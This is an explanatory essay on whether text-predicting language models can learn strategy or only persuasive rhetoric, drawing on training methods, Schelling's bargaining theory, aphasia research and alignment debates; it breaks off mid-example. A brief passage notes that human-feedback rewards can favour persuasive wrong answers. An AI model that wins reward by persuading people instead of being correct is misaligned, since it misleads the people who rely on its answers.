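# Can models trained to predict text learn strategy, or only persuasive language?

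## Strategy, rhetoric and text prediction defined

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of mostly human writing to predict the next piece of text from what came before. Programs trained this way write fluent letters, arguments and sales pitches. Companies also use them as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Some of those actions, such as a bid, a threat or a concession, succeed or fail depending on how someone else responds. Strategy means choosing such actions well. It is an open question whether training on text can produce strategy or only prose that sounds strategic. The answer may differ between a model that has only been trained to predict text and one that was later also rewarded for results.

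### How a language model learns and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RLP* (2025), a paper on training methods, calls next-token prediction the standard objective for the first phase of training and traces it to work by Claude Shannon in 1951 and by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2003. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in an existing text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, so that the token that actually came next gets more probability. The quantity that this procedure reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

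$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the same sum with the opposite sign, as an objective to maximise. A token in the text adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The sum has no term for whether the writer won the argument or the game, but people disagree about what a model must learn to predict such writers well.

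A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces probabilities for the next token. To write text, the software draws a token from these probabilities (a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones), adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Each written token becomes input to later passes, so they can use intermediate results that the model couldn't compute in a single pass. A model may therefore miss a good move in one forward pass but find it after two pages of written reasoning, so researchers have to state which of these a test measured.

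### Base models, post-training and rewards for results

A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. Post-training is any training after that. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the base model used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens of selected material, and a third stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model can handle. Post-training then had three steps, which were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen answers, preference tuning, which makes a better answer more probable than a worse one, and reinforcement learning.

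In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a rule that compares the output with a reference answer. Because the first kind of score reflects what people prefer, a persuasive wrong answer can score well.

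Outcome training, the narrower term, means reinforcement learning that rewards the model for the result it achieves, such as a solved problem or a won game. The reward applies to the whole attempt. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) defines outcome-based rewards as one value per sequence.

Prediction and outcome training can both be described as using a reward, but they reward different things. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the cross-entropy loss as a reward in a one-step episode, in which the actual next token gets the maximum reward and training lowers the probability of all other tokens alike. Prediction rewards a match with one token of an existing text, while outcome training rewards the end of a sequence that the model itself produced and gives every route to that end the same reward.

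STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is close to the border between text prediction and outcome training. It samples answers from a pretrained model, discards those with zero reward, and trains the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss, repeating this for several rounds. Although it uses the same loss as text prediction, STaR is a form of outcome training because it selects the answers by their results.

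Base models have a similar impurity. Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team put instruction data and written-out reasoning into midtraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of that reasoning, and for one set of problems the team kept only answers that a Python program had verified. With the number of tokens held constant, the base model scored higher on every measure when the mix included instruction data and reasoning, and its mathematics score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. So a recent base model may have learned from text written by models trained with rewards, even if it never received a reward itself. The label "base model" specifies the training objective but not the origin of the text. A strategic success by such a model would therefore be weaker evidence about what human writing can teach than it first appears.

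### Strategic competence and rhetorical skill

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) took the word "strategy" from game theory, which separates games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance. In a game of strategy, each player's best course of action depends on what the other players do. Schelling uses "winning" to mean gaining by one's own values, not finishing ahead of an opponent, so a player may win by compromising or by avoiding a fight that would damage both sides.

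Strategic competence is the ability to choose actions that advance a goal when the result depends on how other agents respond. To test it, an experimenter fixes the goal and the payoffs, varies how the other side responds, and checks whether the player shifts towards choices that earn more. A player fails the test if it makes the same offer to opponents who call for different ones, even if the offer looks shrewd and reads well.

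Rhetorical skill is the ability to word messages so that readers or listeners change their beliefs or actions. To test this skill, an experimenter holds the facts and the offer constant, varies only the wording, randomly assigns readers to versions, and measures what they believe or do afterwards. Fluency alone is not enough, because a fluent message may not change what anyone believes or does.

Greater rhetorical skill does not always bring a better bargain. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) denies that skill in debate is a universal advantage, and its example of a house sale gives one reason. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. He could try to persuade the seller that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost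 him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The limit is now real, and he only has to show the seller that it is. The buyer gains by changing his own incentives rather than by eloquence, though Schelling adds that a commitment must also be communicated persuasively to the other side.

### A seller's choice

A smaller sale illustrates the difference with numbers. A buyer has made a standing offer of 60 for a painting. The seller can accept, or refuse and ask for 100. The buyer agrees to pay 100 with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves, in which case the seller gets nothing. A seller who wants the most money on average should refuse only if the expected $100p$ is more than the certain 60, which requires $p$ to exceed 0.6.

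Suppose a plain-spoken seller has a $p$ of 0.4 and an eloquent seller has a $p$ of 0.55. The eloquent seller has more rhetorical skill, because fifteen more of every hundred buyers say yes. But the eloquent seller can expect only 55 after refusing the offer, while the plain-spoken seller gets 60 by accepting it. If greater eloquence raises $p$ to 0.7, refusing is worth 70, so it becomes the right move.

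The two abilities are therefore distinct, but the value of each depends on the other. For a seller who always makes the right choice, a rise in $p$ from 0.4 to 0.55 is worth nothing, and a rise from 0.55 to 0.7 is worth 10. For a seller who refuses every offer, each rise is worth 15. An experimenter who recorded only the income of sellers who refuse every offer would see it rise steadily with persuasiveness, and might mistake the most persuasive seller for the best strategist. The experimenter could easily measure strategy separately by telling each seller the value of $p$ and recording the choice, and persuasion by having every seller ask for 100 and counting the acceptances.

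The example simplifies bargaining by holding $p$ fixed, so the seller faces a gamble rather than another player. In actual bargaining, $p$ depends on what the buyer expects the seller to do. A buyer who thinks the seller will eventually accept 60 has good reason to turn down 100. Schelling describes pure bargaining as a situation in which each party is guided mainly by its expectations of what the other will accept. Strategic competence then includes estimating $p$, and sometimes changing it through an act such as the house buyer's bet, as well as comparing it with 0.6.

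The two sellers also illustrate a double dissociation, in which each of two abilities is found intact where the other is weak. This pattern is evidence that the abilities are separate. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, and neuropsychologists use it mainly for patients with different brain injuries. Half of the pattern is weaker evidence, because if many people argue well and bargain badly, bargaining may just be a harder task that draws on the same ability. That explanation fails if other people bargain well and argue badly.

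### Planning and goal-directed behaviour

Planning means choosing an action by working out the later states it leads to. Lookahead means computing something about a later step before committing to an earlier one, and its depth is the number of steps considered. A chess player who considers a move, the reply and a second move looks three steps ahead. A good test of planning uses cases where the most attractive first step leads to a worse outcome, because a player with sound habits but no foresight can pass the others. Planning and strategy only partly overlap. Packing a van takes planning but involves no opponent, and a practised bluff is strategic but may need hardly any planning.

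Goal-directed behaviour adapts to changing circumstances to reach the same goal. Psychologists contrast it with habit, which depends less on the value of the result. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested language models for goal-directed behaviour in a simulated world of blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). In one task, the model had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height from a set of blocks. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status report had the same chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. In another task, a half-built tower fell down, and the model could start again or give up.

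Everitt and colleagues also separate goal-directedness from capability. They first test a model on each part of a task alone, then predict the score it would reach on the whole task with full use of those abilities, and compute

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{full-use score} - \text{random score}}$$

Suppose a model's goal is to build a high tower. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm, but it builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it added only half of the 3 cm that its skill could have added to the random result. A model that measures badly could build a lower tower and still score 1, if that tower was as high as its skill allowed.

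Most of the eight models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Newer models may well differ, but the paper's warning about one of its alternative measures still applies. Counting how many times a model repeats a measurement is an unreliable test of persistence, because language models can get stuck writing the same output repeatedly, and the count cannot distinguish this from deliberate effort.

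### Three questions

With these terms in hand, the original question divides into three:

- Are strategic competence and rhetorical skill distinct abilities? Studies of people can bear on this as well as studies of machines.
- Can next-token prediction alone produce strategic competence? Direct evidence has to come from base models, or from small models that researchers train from scratch on prediction.
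- Can prediction followed by outcome training produce it?

A model trained on outcomes may have learned strategy from the rewards rather than from text, so its success does not show that text prediction was sufficient. Post-training may also have weakened or masked an ability the base model had, so a post-trained model's failure is poor evidence that prediction cannot teach strategy.

Nearly every commercial model that researchers test provides evidence only about text prediction followed by outcome training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which can produce a long chain of thought before they respond. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text in the training corpus, along with prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning. Anyone who queries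 such a model sees the combined effect of all its training, and the company seldom offers the earlier base model for comparison. OpenAI did sell access to two old base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Its *Deprecations* page set their shutdown for 28 September 2026, and a later version of OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them. Even a model with downloadable parameters may lack a public base version, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B.

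Researchers can still study the effects of prediction alone in smaller models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six downloadable base models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. For three of the six, the developers also released versions saved after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see at which stage a behaviour changes. The RL-Zero line of Olmo 3 models skips the stage of imitating chosen answers and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. This makes it unusually suitable for isolating the effect of rewards. But its training tasks are mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix, so a study of strategy would have to supply opponents.

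## Evidence from people on language and planning

A stroke can destroy most of a person's language, a condition called aphasia, and leave much of the brain intact. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review studies of people with aphasia and brain scans of healthy people. They conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language. Some patients with severe aphasia could still do mathematics, reason about causes, find their way around and understand what another person believed. If people reasoned in words and grammar, these patients should have lost those abilities too. The review cites only one patient study of planning, the ability closest to strategy.

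### Patients who lost grammar but kept arithmetic and logic

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. All three could match most single words to pictures, but they couldn't use grammar. When they heard "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed, they did no better than chance. Order matters in subtraction too, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. The men each got between 35 and 40 right out of 40 subtractions of this kind.

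| Patient | Spoken sentences (of 100, chance 50) | Addition (of 20) | Subtraction (of 20) | Multiplication (of 20) | Division (of 20) | Bracket problems (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.A. | 49 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 45 |
| S.O. | 32 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 11 | 52 |
| P.R. | 38 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 43 |

Anyone who works through a bracket problem such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right, ignoring the brackets, gets 24 instead of 6. No patient made that kind of error more than four times. The result doesn't depend on S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical skill, since he had the lowest scores in multiplication and division.

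In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) gave harder reasoning tasks to S.A., by then 78, and to a 50-year-old man, G.S. In one task, the patient saw a list of numbers turn into another list, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. He had to guess the rule, try it on a new list and revise it if he was wrong. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 healthy people. On a standard test of completing shape patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

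The three papers cover only four men, because S.A. and P.R. are also the two patients in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Kean and colleagues defend the small sample by arguing that such profound aphasia is rare, and that milder cases would prove less because those patients might be reasoning with the language they have left. This is a fair defence for a claim about necessity, since one man who reasons well without grammar is enough to show that reasoning doesn't require it. But four men can't show how much language normally helps. The arithmetic and logic tasks also didn't include an opponent, so they test parts of strategic competence at most.

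### What brain scans add

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers use it to locate a person's language network, a set of areas on the left side of the brain that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words, and then check whether those areas also respond when the person reasons. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas barely respond during arithmetic, logic, memory tasks, reading computer code or thinking about other people's thoughts. Demanding problems instead engage the multiple demand network, which lies in both hemispheres, and reasoning about other minds engages a third network. Strategy probably draws on both of these other networks, because it requires working out consequences and predicting how someone will respond.

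Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, with 17 to 23 doing each reasoning task. In one task, people judged short written arguments, some easy and some hard. The language areas responded strongly to both, as expected when people read sentences, but no more strongly to the hard ones. Activity in these areas was slightly higher when people worked out a number rule than when they applied a known one, a difference of 0.26 in percent signal change. The difference between sentences and invented words was 1.55.

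The brain's multiple demand network responded to rule-finding and shape patterns, but hard arguments engaged other brain areas. Reasoning therefore seems to consist of several abilities, and a good score on a logic test may be weak evidence of planning ability.

Brain scans can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task needs it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required* reports that the language network was active when healthy people made nonverbal judgements about events, but that patients with severe damage to the network could still make such judgements.

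### Fluent speech with impaired reasoning

Patients who can reason without grammar are half of the evidence for a double dissociation between language and reasoning. The other half would be people who speak fluently but reason or plan badly. Fedorenko and colleagues name several such groups: people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome (genetic conditions that cause varying degrees of intellectual disability), people with schizophrenia, and people who have trouble solving problems after a brain injury but keep full command of language.

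This half of the evidence is weaker on the question of strategy. The review describes language in the genetic conditions as close to typical and allows for subtle deficits, so the contrast is less stark than in S.A., who had severe aphasia and normal logic. Intellectual disability is also much broader than poor planning. "Intact language" here means that a person can process word meanings and build sentences, which is a lower standard than being able to persuade a listener. The cases show that fluent speech is poor evidence of sound reasoning, but they don't provide an example of someone who is unusually persuasive and plans badly.

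### Larger patient groups point the other way

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, analysed the records of groups of stroke patients rather than a few striking cases. In one analysis, 60 patients put pictures in order to tell a story. The 37 with aphasia averaged 35%, and the 23 without it averaged 61%. On a control task, finding what was missing from a picture, the averages were 49% and 69%. That difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and size of the injury.

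The contrast between the two tasks is less clear than it looks. More of the aphasic patients scored in the impaired range on the control task (18.9%) than on the reasoning task (13.5%). Their brain injuries were also more than four times as large on average, a difference that is hard to correct with a statistical adjustment.

A second analysis gives stronger support. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires a person to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the examiner changes it without warning. Among 81 patients, those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of 6 categories, and those without it completed 4.4. Every patient with either of the two kinds of aphasia that most damage comprehension completed one category or none. Baldo and colleagues looked for a patient with very poor comprehension who still did well and didn't find one.

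Baldo and colleagues also suggest why the single-case studies had different results. The patients in those studies had lost grammar but still understood words, and may have kept some inner speech. Patients in the larger groups who had lost only grammar also did fairly well. S.A. fits this description, since in 2005 he matched 60 of 66 spoken words to pictures. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke damages neighbouring areas regardless of their function, so language and reasoning can fail together without depending on each other. This explanation is plausible but hard to check in patients with such large injuries. The two groups of researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Baldo and colleagues claim only that language supports complex reasoning, not that it is indispensable.

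In one reported case, a patient with severe aphasia passed tests of reasoning about what one person believes about another person's belief, but did very badly on card sorting and similar tests. A good negotiator needs both to predict what others think and to adjust their own behaviour, and these abilities may therefore fail separately.

Evidence from people who grew up without language addresses a different question, whether language is needed to acquire reasoning. "Chelsea", who was born deaf, had no exposure to language until she was 32. She scored in the average range or above on block and jigsaw puzzles. On a test of visual patterns, however, she solved all the items that required simple completion but only 20% of those that required her to relate several features. She had also had no schooling, so her results are hard to interpret. Fedorenko and colleagues report that other language-deprived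 people do learn mathematics and relational reasoning, though with some delays, and note that they lack an important source of information about the world.

### Blocking inner speech

Researchers can also disrupt inner speech in healthy people. In articulatory suppression, a person repeats a syllable or recites the days of the week while doing another task. If performance on that task falls further than it does with a non-verbal distraction, researchers infer that inner speech was helping.

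Suppression has had its most consistent effect on task switching. The mixing cost is how much slower people are in a block of trials that mixes two tasks than in a block with one task. The switching cost is the extra delay, within a mixed block, on trials where the task changes. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* reports that in most studies suppression raised the mixing cost but not the switching cost, and that tapping raised neither. This suggests that people use inner speech more to keep track of what they are supposed to do than to carry out the change. An experiment by Dunbar and Sussman, described in *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, is consistent with this. When the rule in the card-sorting test first changed, healthy people under suppression kept following the old rule more often,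 and listening for tones had no such effect.

Evidence on planning itself is more indirect. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which children who talked themselves through the Tower of London, a puzzle that rewards working out moves in advance, tended to do better, though this is only a correlation. They also cite work in which inner speech helped European Americans with non-verbal reasoning but could disrupt it in East Asian Americans, so talking to oneself may be a learned strategy rather than a fixed part of how people reason.

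Reviewers are cautious about this evidence. *Inner Speech* treats rehearsing words in short-term memory as the best-known function of inner speech, and argues that claims about problem-solving need to be checked separately for each kind of task. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* finds that researchers use many different suppression tasks, so it isn't obvious which one to choose. Kean and colleagues add that many experiments don't compare suppression with an equally difficult distraction, and that repeating syllables occupies the brain areas for articulating and hearing speech, which are separate from the language network.

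They suggest that words help in the way digits or diagrams do, by letting people store intermediate results outside the main computation. A chain of thought does a similar job for a language model. Writing down steps improves the answer in both cases, but that doesn't show that the reasoning consists of language.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, apply the findings about the brain to machines. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is producing correct grammar and using words with their proper meanings, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to accomplish goals in the world. Functional competence also draws on abilities outside language, such as logical and social reasoning.

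Their account implies that training on word prediction should produce formal competence more readily than functional competence. By the time of the paper, models had already achieved formal competence, but consistent functional performance was harder to reach and often required something beyond next-word prediction. Because the claim is about difficulty, it is compatible with a model that reasons well after outcome training. A base model that performed consistently well on strategic tasks would count against it, particularly if its training text contained no reasoning written by other models.

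Persuading someone is a way of accomplishing a goal with language, so rhetorical skill belongs under functional competence, along with strategic competence. A grammatical letter that convinces nobody demonstrates only formal competence. The studies of aphasia therefore support a separation between well-formed language and thought, but they don't show whether persuasion and strategy are separate from each other.

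*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes the basis of the distinction. It argues that even if adults use different brain mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, language and thought need not have developed separately, and language may influence many kinds of thinking that tests of aphasic patients leave out. Varley and colleagues made a similar point in 2005, when they suggested that grammar might help children learn mathematics that adults can do without it. This objection matters here because the question is what language models can learn from text.

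### What predicts results in negotiation

Negotiation requires both strategy and talk, so studies of negotiators might show which matters more. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein's meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, pooled the results of many studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits each predicted outcomes to some degree. Researchers had long believed, based on an early review of limited data, that individual differences hardly mattered.

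*Sense and sensibility*, a study of simulated negotiations between an employee and a recruiter, found no relationship between general mental ability and the outcome. People who were better at recognising emotions reached deals with higher joint gains, and their counterparts gained more individually. By Schelling's standard, a skill that benefits the other side is strategic only if the negotiator cares about the other side's gain or gets something in return.

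These results can't separate verbal from general ability, because a measure of general mental ability combines different skills into one score. The outcome, like the painting sellers' income, is also a composite. A clearer study would measure verbal and non-verbal ability separately, and score choices separately from persuasion. *The Smart Negotiator*, a theoretical paper, says few scholars had paid much attention to what makes a negotiator smart.

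### From brains to networks trained on text

Separation of language and reasoning in the brain doesn't mean that a language model must also keep them separate. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the separation is an inevitable result of the two tasks' demands or an accident of evolution, and they propose using neural networks to find out. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) accordingly treats separation within the models as something to measure. The answer wouldn't settle how capable a model is, because a network could use the same parameters for grammar and planning and do both well, or use separate ones and plan badly.

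The brain's language network doesn't plan, but this doesn't show that a model trained on text can't. Neuroscientists identify the network by what it responds to, whereas a language model is named for its training data, which include proofs, accounts of games and records of negotiations that people produced using all of their abilities. Fedorenko and colleagues deny that people think in language, but they describe it as a powerful means of passing on knowledge. Text may therefore contain a good deal of information about strategy, even if its writers planned without words.

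## Arguments from the training objective

Even if text contains a lot of information about strategy, prediction may be a poor way to learn it. Several writers have tried to work out from the training objective alone what a text predictor could learn. They disagree about how capable an ideal predictor would have to be, whether training would ever produce one, and what happens when a system built to predict starts to act. The objective alone doesn't establish what any particular network has learned, so their arguments are most useful for showing where to look for evidence.

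### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

It is natural to assume that a model trained to predict human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against this. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about the risks of AI, and GPT, the name of OpenAI's series of language models, stands in his post for any large text predictor. His argument has three steps:

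- The loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the actual next token, whatever process produced that token.
- Some tokens are easy to write and very hard to predict.
- Training therefore still favours improvement after the model has matched the abilities of the writers.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. A writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them in a minute, but a predictor that has read only the product, 8,633, has to factor it. He accepts that no GPT will do this for large primes. In another of his examples, the results section of a paper reports what happened in an experiment, so a predictor has to forecast the result. He also points out that a person may spend an hour writing verses that the model has to predict as it reads. The same reasoning applies to a record of a negotiation, where a better predictor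 would have to anticipate each side's next offer from incomplete information.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the post that he too expects a predictor to become much smarter than a person in the limit. But he objects that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals little about a model that is far from perfect. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. Yet a program trained on this game that wins a third of the time has learned nothing of interest.

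Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied, also accepts that prediction has no human ceiling but rejects part of the reasoning. He argues that brains predict too, and that predicting everything that reaches a person's senses would be just as hard in the limit as predicting the internet. People and language models differ in the data they receive and the computation available to them. A predictor with limited resources would not use them to model a writer's random slips. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. Later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagree about whether the post keeps to that modest claim. One reviewer adds that the question was academic by 2024, because developers were using synthetic data and several other kinds of training. That is a fair comment on commercial products,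 but it doesn't address what a model can learn from text alone.

Another commenter, titotal, expected a model trained on human chess games to learn to model how a champion such as Magnus Carlsen would play, and to lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the result before the events. If the training games name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when given a heading that names its side as the winner. Researchers have since proved that a predictor can play better than the players it learned from under some conditions, but a heading may not be enough to produce the best play, as a simple card game shows.

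Christiano also drew a distinction that matters more for strategy than the ceiling does. A model might use good reasoning to predict what a person will write, or it might produce good reasoning by predicting what a person would write while thinking through a problem. One test is to compare asking a model directly how a news story will turn out with asking it to continue the written thoughts of a person trying to work that out. If the second method gives better answers, the model has copied useful steps of human reasoning, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He thought that GPT-4-era models were better by the first method in some ways and by the second in others. A model that learned strategy by copying would depend on text in which people explain their choices, and would do much better with a chain of thought than in a single forward pass.

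### Whether training can reach strategy in small steps

An objective can favour an ability that training never finds. The algorithm changes the parameters in small steps, and each step has to reduce the loss more or less immediately. If an ability reduces the loss only once all its parts are in place, training may never find it. Yudkowsky, who sees no ceiling on prediction, expressed such a doubt in 2021 in written conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with more optimistic views.

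Yudkowsky distinguished shallow patterns from deep problem-solving patterns. He described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns interacting. The deep patterns are the ones people reuse when they go from chipping stone tools to handling other people or proving theorems. He described the problems that require them abstractly as a search for an input whose result gets a high score, which is close to the definition of planning.

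In another exchange, Yudkowsky explained why text might not teach these patterns. Mammals reason about space, early humans chipped handaxes and children play with building bricks, and each of these was a step towards the ability to investigate causes and design things. Scientific writing came later, and readers who have been through the earlier steps can understand it easily. A network that starts with the writing may have no such sequence to follow, and can reduce its loss by adding more shallow patterns. He suspected that more layers of the same network would not produce a true artificial general intelligence, but said that his model of intelligence rules out very little.

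Ngo argued that a system could understand the world significantly better than people do and still be much less of an agent. He expected systems trained mainly to predict the world to lack, by default, much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He attributed the difference to evolution, which selected people who had to keep themselves alive all day and who started life with little of their parents' knowledge, while a text predictor faces neither pressure. Ngo granted that some level of intelligence might require the machinery for pursuing goals, but he thought that this level could be well above the human one.

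Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. For example, no one could build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Explaining strategy and carrying it out may or may not be that closely related. On Ngo's view, a model could give excellent advice about a negotiation but conduct one badly. If Yudkowsky is right that the two abilities have much in common, a model with real depth in one should show it in the other, and good advice from a model that negotiates badly would suggest that the model was recombining text.

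Ngo and Yudkowsky later looked for a test on which their predictions would differ. Ngo suggested giving people who score low on intelligence tests an economics textbook for a month, then comparing them with GPT-3 on questions such as what happens to inflation when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 had learned from many arguments rather than a textbook. He said it had breadth but not depth. Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky answered that a model could do this using points it had read elsewhere and still be unable to do science.

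Ngo pointed out that this answer makes the doubt hard to refute through conversation. The answer is still reasonable, because success in debate is mainly evidence of rhetorical skill, and a debater can borrow reasoning from what it has read. Strategic tasks are a better test, because an experimenter can invent the payoffs so that no text contains the right move.

Commercial models have improved enormously since GPT-3, but most have also had outcome training, which is another way to learn the deep patterns. Yudkowsky's doubt about text doesn't rule this out. He did extend the doubt to models rewarded for text that people like, but that reward is a weaker signal than a solved problem. A direct test of the doubt would check whether a model trained only on prediction can solve problems that require more than recombining what it has read.

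### Strategies that belong to a simulated author

A different argument is that a text predictor can produce strategic behaviour, but that the behaviour is not the model's own. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) summarises work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that describes a language model as a general simulator, able to play the role of many different agents. On this view, the model is at any point simulating a weighted combination of all the authors who might have written the text so far. If a letter begins with a complaint about the rent, the author could be a tenant, a tenant's lawyer or a novelist, and each further sentence shifts the weights.

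Supporters of this account compare the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern the movement of a person with a plan and of a rock, but the laws don't share the person's goal. By the same reasoning, a network that continues both a general's orders and a soup recipe has neither the general's aims nor the cook's. Jacob Andreas reached a related conclusion in 2022 by starting from the training data. He argued that a good predictor has to model the goals of whoever produced a text, so language models learn at least to represent some aspects of agency.

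A strategy carried out in role can still be real. Suppose a model plays an art dealer in the painting sale described earlier. It accepts the offer of 60 when the buyer will pay 100 with probability 0.4, refuses when the probability is 0.7, and chooses equally well with other prices it has never seen. This passes the test of strategic competence. The network must have compared the two expected incomes, because nothing else was there to do it. An actor can play a surgeon without knowing how to operate because the outcome is scripted, but an actor who plays a chess champion in an unscripted game against a real opponent has to find the moves.

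The role also affects how strong the play is, because a predictor continues a weak player's game with weak moves. Yudkowsky gives the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to guess and perform that person's mistakes, which doesn't make her prone to them herself. A poor result in one role is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The role may also change partway through a task. If the goal belongs to a character implied by the preceding text, a long conversation could gradually imply a different character, and a plan that needs twenty consistent turns might fail at the twelfth.

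Experimenters can measure this kind of instability. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests meant to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. In the painting example, an experimenter might insert a few paragraphs in another writer's style and see whether the dealer's later choices still fit the payoffs.

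### Watching an expert and acting like one

A predictor that reads a record of someone's actions can infer from them what the person knew. When the predictor itself acts, it can make a serious mistake by drawing the same kind of inference from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

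A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half of the time, and that a prize will follow. Now the model chooses a box by sampling from its own predictions. It picks one at random, reads the choice as it would read an expert's, and predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is one half. In the notation of causal inference, where $do(a)$ means that someone set the action $a$ from outside instead of observing it,

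$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. It arises because the hidden location of the prize influenced both the expert's action and the result, but the model's action doesn't depend on that location. More records wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the records perfectly.

Their second example shows how the mistake can persist in the face of bad results. A player has five slot machines. The best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model of this expert, which doesn't know the best machine, starts by giving each a probability of 0.2. Suppose that it happens to choose machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an expert's, the probability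 that machine 3 is the best becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

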